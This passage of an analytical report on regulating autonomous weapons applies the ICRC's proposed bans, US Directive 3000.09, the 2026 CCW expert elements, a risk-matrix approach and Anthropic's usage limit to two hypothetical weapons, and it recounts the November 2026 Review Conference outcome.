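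The ban on unpredictable weapons needs careful wording. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that whoever launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when or where. If that made a weapon unpredictable, the first tier would cover nearly all autonomous weapons and leave the second almost empty. A better test is whether the users know how the weapon will behave in the conditions it is likely to meet. The navy in Case A cannot name the ship its munition will hit, but it may know very well which radar signals the munition will follow. The word "sufficiently" is still vague, because somebody has to decide whether a failure rate of 1 in 100 is low enough.

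The ban on targeting people is easier to apply. Its main advantage for unlikely disasters is that it does not require a probability, so a soldier can refuse to launch the swarm without estimating the chance of the umbrella fault. The ban rules out Case B even if the drones never make a mistake. But it would also forbid a machine that killed fewer bystanders than soldiers do.

Case A avoids both prohibitions if the tests are good, but it may fail the restrictions. The munitions attack radars rather than people, over a limited stretch of sea, but nobody can recall them, and the ICRC wants a person to be able to intervene in time. Read strictly, the restrictions would therefore forbid any weapon with the human out of the loop, including this one. A looser reading would allow a munition that flies briefly over a small area and destroys itself if it finds nothing, since these limits also reduce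 the harm.

According to Edwards, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, would ban weapons that target people "by design or in practice". The words "in practice" could matter for Case A, because sailors work close to a ship's radar. If those words cover anyone whom an attack on a machine will predictably kill, the ban would forbid autonomous attacks on almost any crewed ship or vehicle.

### The American directive

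The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not forbid any type of autonomous weapon outright. A person does not necessarily have to approve each attack, because an officer who decides where, when and against what to release a weapon may have exercised enough judgement.

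The directive mostly requires evidence. Developers must test the weapon realistically, including against an enemy who adapts, and show that it works as expected. They must also reduce the chance and the consequences of unintended attacks. If the weapon cannot finish its task within the time and area the commander intended, it should stop or ask an operator for instructions. Senior officials review most fully autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Some supervised defences, like the ship's gun with an automatic mode, do not need this review. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

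This is close to Zając's view that supporters of a weapon should have to prove that it works. It also covers how much damage the weapon could do, which a simple accuracy test would miss. Its weakness is that the organisation that wants the weapon also judges the evidence. The waiver is available when time is short, which is also when officials are most likely to accept poor tests.

Case A could pass if the navy tested the munitions well. Case B would have much more trouble passing, because the drones would need to cope with armed civilians and deliberate deception, and for thirty minutes could not ask anyone for instructions. But the directive leaves the decision to officials, who might find the evidence good enough or think the need too urgent to wait.

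### What the experts agreed in September

The experts from the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted their report on 4 September 2026. In August the ICRC had urged states to keep the draft's prohibitions. Agreement was in doubt until the last day, and three diplomats told Le Poidevin, a Reuters reporter, that American and Russian opposition might prevent it. After the adoption, Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

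The most detailed account of the result is Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official documents. The agreed elements ask states to

- keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command,
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation,
- make it possible to stop or disable the weapon where feasible, and
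- guard against biased data and people's tendency to trust machines too much.

The text also states that people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

States disagree about how much this adds to existing law. France told the meeting that the report contains clear prohibitions and confirms the two-tier approach. According to the Japanese report, the ICRC thinks that states merely restated general principles and failed to agree on what to prohibit. It says that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct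 control.

The ICRC's reading is more convincing for anybody who wants to know which weapons an army must give up. In Case B, the drones' thirty minutes and single town might count as limits on duration and area. The army would still have to obey the ordinary rule against attacking civilians, but a government confident in its software could argue that its army did. Nobody would have agreed in advance that a swarm hunting people is unacceptable. Case A would probably satisfy the elements, especially as a navy could say that recalling the munitions was not feasible.

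### Scoring the risk

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Alexander Blanchard and colleagues propose a more flexible framework, adapted from one that climate scientists use. It places each risk in a table by likelihood and severity. Governments and other interested groups would then decide together which combinations they can tolerate.

This method avoids treating every autonomous weapon alike. The harm in Case A might be judged moderately unlikely and limited, so regulators could allow the weapon under conditions. The method also requires people to discuss how much risk they will accept, instead of leaving that decision to whoever writes the test. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say who belongs to the "community" that decides. The townspeople in Case B, for instance, would have a strong claim to take part but very little chance of doing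 so.

In Case B, likelihood is harder to judge than severity. A shared fault could cause up to 1,000 deaths, but nobody can say whether it is "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and moving the swarm by one row in the table could change the verdict. Choosing between these labels still requires a probability estimate, which the army lacks. The participants could agree beforehand to treat a catastrophic risk of unknown likelihood as intolerable until somebody can set a bound on that likelihood, which would put the burden of proof on the army.

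### A company's limit

A company can also limit how an army uses its software. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, let the military use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that supplying it for them would endanger both soldiers and civilians. His objection depends on that lack of reliability. He thought such weapons might prove important for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

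The Pentagon answered that it did not want to use Claude for either purpose, that the law already governed its conduct, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged that declaration in court.

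The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's argument was about whether the software was good enough, and the Pentagon's was about who should judge that. The Pentagon has a point, because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and a supplier that could switch off a weapon in wartime would be dangerous. Anthropic also has a point, because a manufacturer often knows its product's faults better than the customer does, and an engineer should not have to sell a part for a use in which he expects it to fail. If a maker calls its own software unreliable, against its commercial interest, an army should want very good evidence before deciding otherwise.

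Such a limit is narrow, though, because Anthropic's covered only its own models and another supplier could take its place. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Its published wording bars OpenAI's systems from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the limit changes if the policy changes.

### The two cases compared

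| Line | What it forbids | Evidence it calls for | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Unpredictable weapons and those that target people | Users can understand, predict and explain the effects | Avoids the prohibitions but may fail the rule on human intervention | Forbidden |
| Directive 3000.09 | No type of weapon outright | Realistic tests, usually with senior review | Possible after good tests | Unlikely to pass honest tests, but not forbidden |
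| September elements | What existing law forbids | People can understand the use and expected effects | Probably acceptable | Each government would decide |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Risks above an agreed tolerance | A judgement of likelihood and severity | Probably tolerable with conditions | Depends on how people treat an unknown likelihood |
| Anthropic's limit | Use of its models in fully autonomous weapons | Enough reliability to satisfy the company | Little effect, since a radar seeker needs no such model | Rules out Claude but not other software |

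The five lines protect against different disasters. Testing, which is central to the American directive, works best against frequent, separate errors. Limits on scale and duration reduce the damage from a fault that nobody has found, so they are more useful against a shared failure.

None of these measures does much to prevent escalation. A restricted area may keep two countries' machines apart, but a weapon that passes every test on its own range can still react badly to a foreign weapon it was never tested against. Deliberate mass killing is also hard to prevent, because weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals. According to Anews, the UN human rights office fears this will happen unless states prohibit such weapons. Terrorists would not obey a prohibition, but it could make the finished weapons harder to buy.

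### The November conference

States had a chance to turn the September elements into law at the convention's Review Conference, which takes place every five years. It opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November.

The number of states that support new rules depends on what one counts. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, lists over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Edwards reports the campaign's figure of 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement, and about a dozen against. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained.

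Proposals for the next step differed widely. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a protocol, a binding addition to the convention, after one year of negotiation. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed much the same, with 25 days of talks in 2027. They wanted to settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiation rather than discuss them again first.

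The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. It argued that states could adopt non-binding rules without waiting for ratification and update them as technology changed. It also wanted to avoid having different legal rules for countries inside and outside a treaty. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that these weapons could have big humanitarian advantages, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

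The conference adopted a compromise. The group of experts will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. By then it is to produce an instrument setting out how the law of war applies to these weapons and how to implement it. The conference left the instrument's legal nature open, and the experts will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The delegates settled on "develop" instead.

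Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

There has been some progress, since the experts previously had to collect elements for an instrument and now have to write one. But they must agree by consensus, so one state can block the result, and the states that opposed a treaty in November can do so again in 2028. The conference could not agree on its agenda. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not settle anything, and Panama had suggested that five days a year would be enough if the talks were only going to repeat themselves.

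The General Assembly can act by majority, so the states that want a treaty could try there. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving the talks because that might deepen the divisions. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and Japan has argued that rules work only if the countries with advanced technology take part. A strict treaty without the United States, Russia and China would not cover many of the most capable weapons, but a text that all three accept may forbid very little. The strict treaty could still stop its members from building or selling a weapon like the swarm, and make it easier to criticise those who do.

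Until at least 2028, then, the fate of both cases depends on existing law and on each government's own rules.

### When to decide again

Whatever a government decides, it will rely on facts that can change. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out that many states already have a duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It is less clear when an altered weapon counts as new. At the preparatory meeting, France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems among the questions the experts had not settled.

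This is a large gap for software, because an update can change a weapon's behaviour more than a new engine would. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when a system changes, for instance through machine learning, and this is a sensible rule for any country. If the navy in Case A corrects a spelling mistake on a display, a quick check may be enough, but a change in how the munition recognises a radar calls for a new series of tests.

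A change in use should require a new decision, just as a change in software does. Searching a coast, or releasing 100 munitions instead of ten, would require the navy to get one. So would a change in the surroundings, such as a new ferry route or signs that the enemy has learned to imitate a naval radar.

Accidents and near misses should also reopen the question. Suppose the navy has accepted a failure rate of 1 in 100. If that figure is right, the chance of at least one wrong attack in 50 missions is about 40 percent, so a single mistake is weak evidence that the true rate is above 1 in 100. The chance of three or more is only about 1.4 percent, so the navy should stop using the munition if that happens. It should still investigate even one mistake, because every munition may have the same fault. It should also investigate when a munition strays outside its area and hits nothing, or it may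 get used to such near misses, as NASA did with the damaged seals.

New evidence can also count in the weapon's favour. The army in Case B might show in independent tests that its drones recognise armed civilians much better than trained operators do, even when people try to fool the drones. That would answer the contingent objections, though not the ICRC's objection to targeting people. Or the enemy might learn to jam every link, making the supervised drones useless. A government should look again in either situation, but urgency is only a reason to examine the evidence faster and does not make the evidence any better.

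An expiry date on the permission also deals with changes that have no obvious date, such as the gradual loss of crews who could do the job without the munitions. When the permission expires, the people who want to keep the weapon have to make their case again, using the latest record of failures. If they cannot, they have to stop using it.
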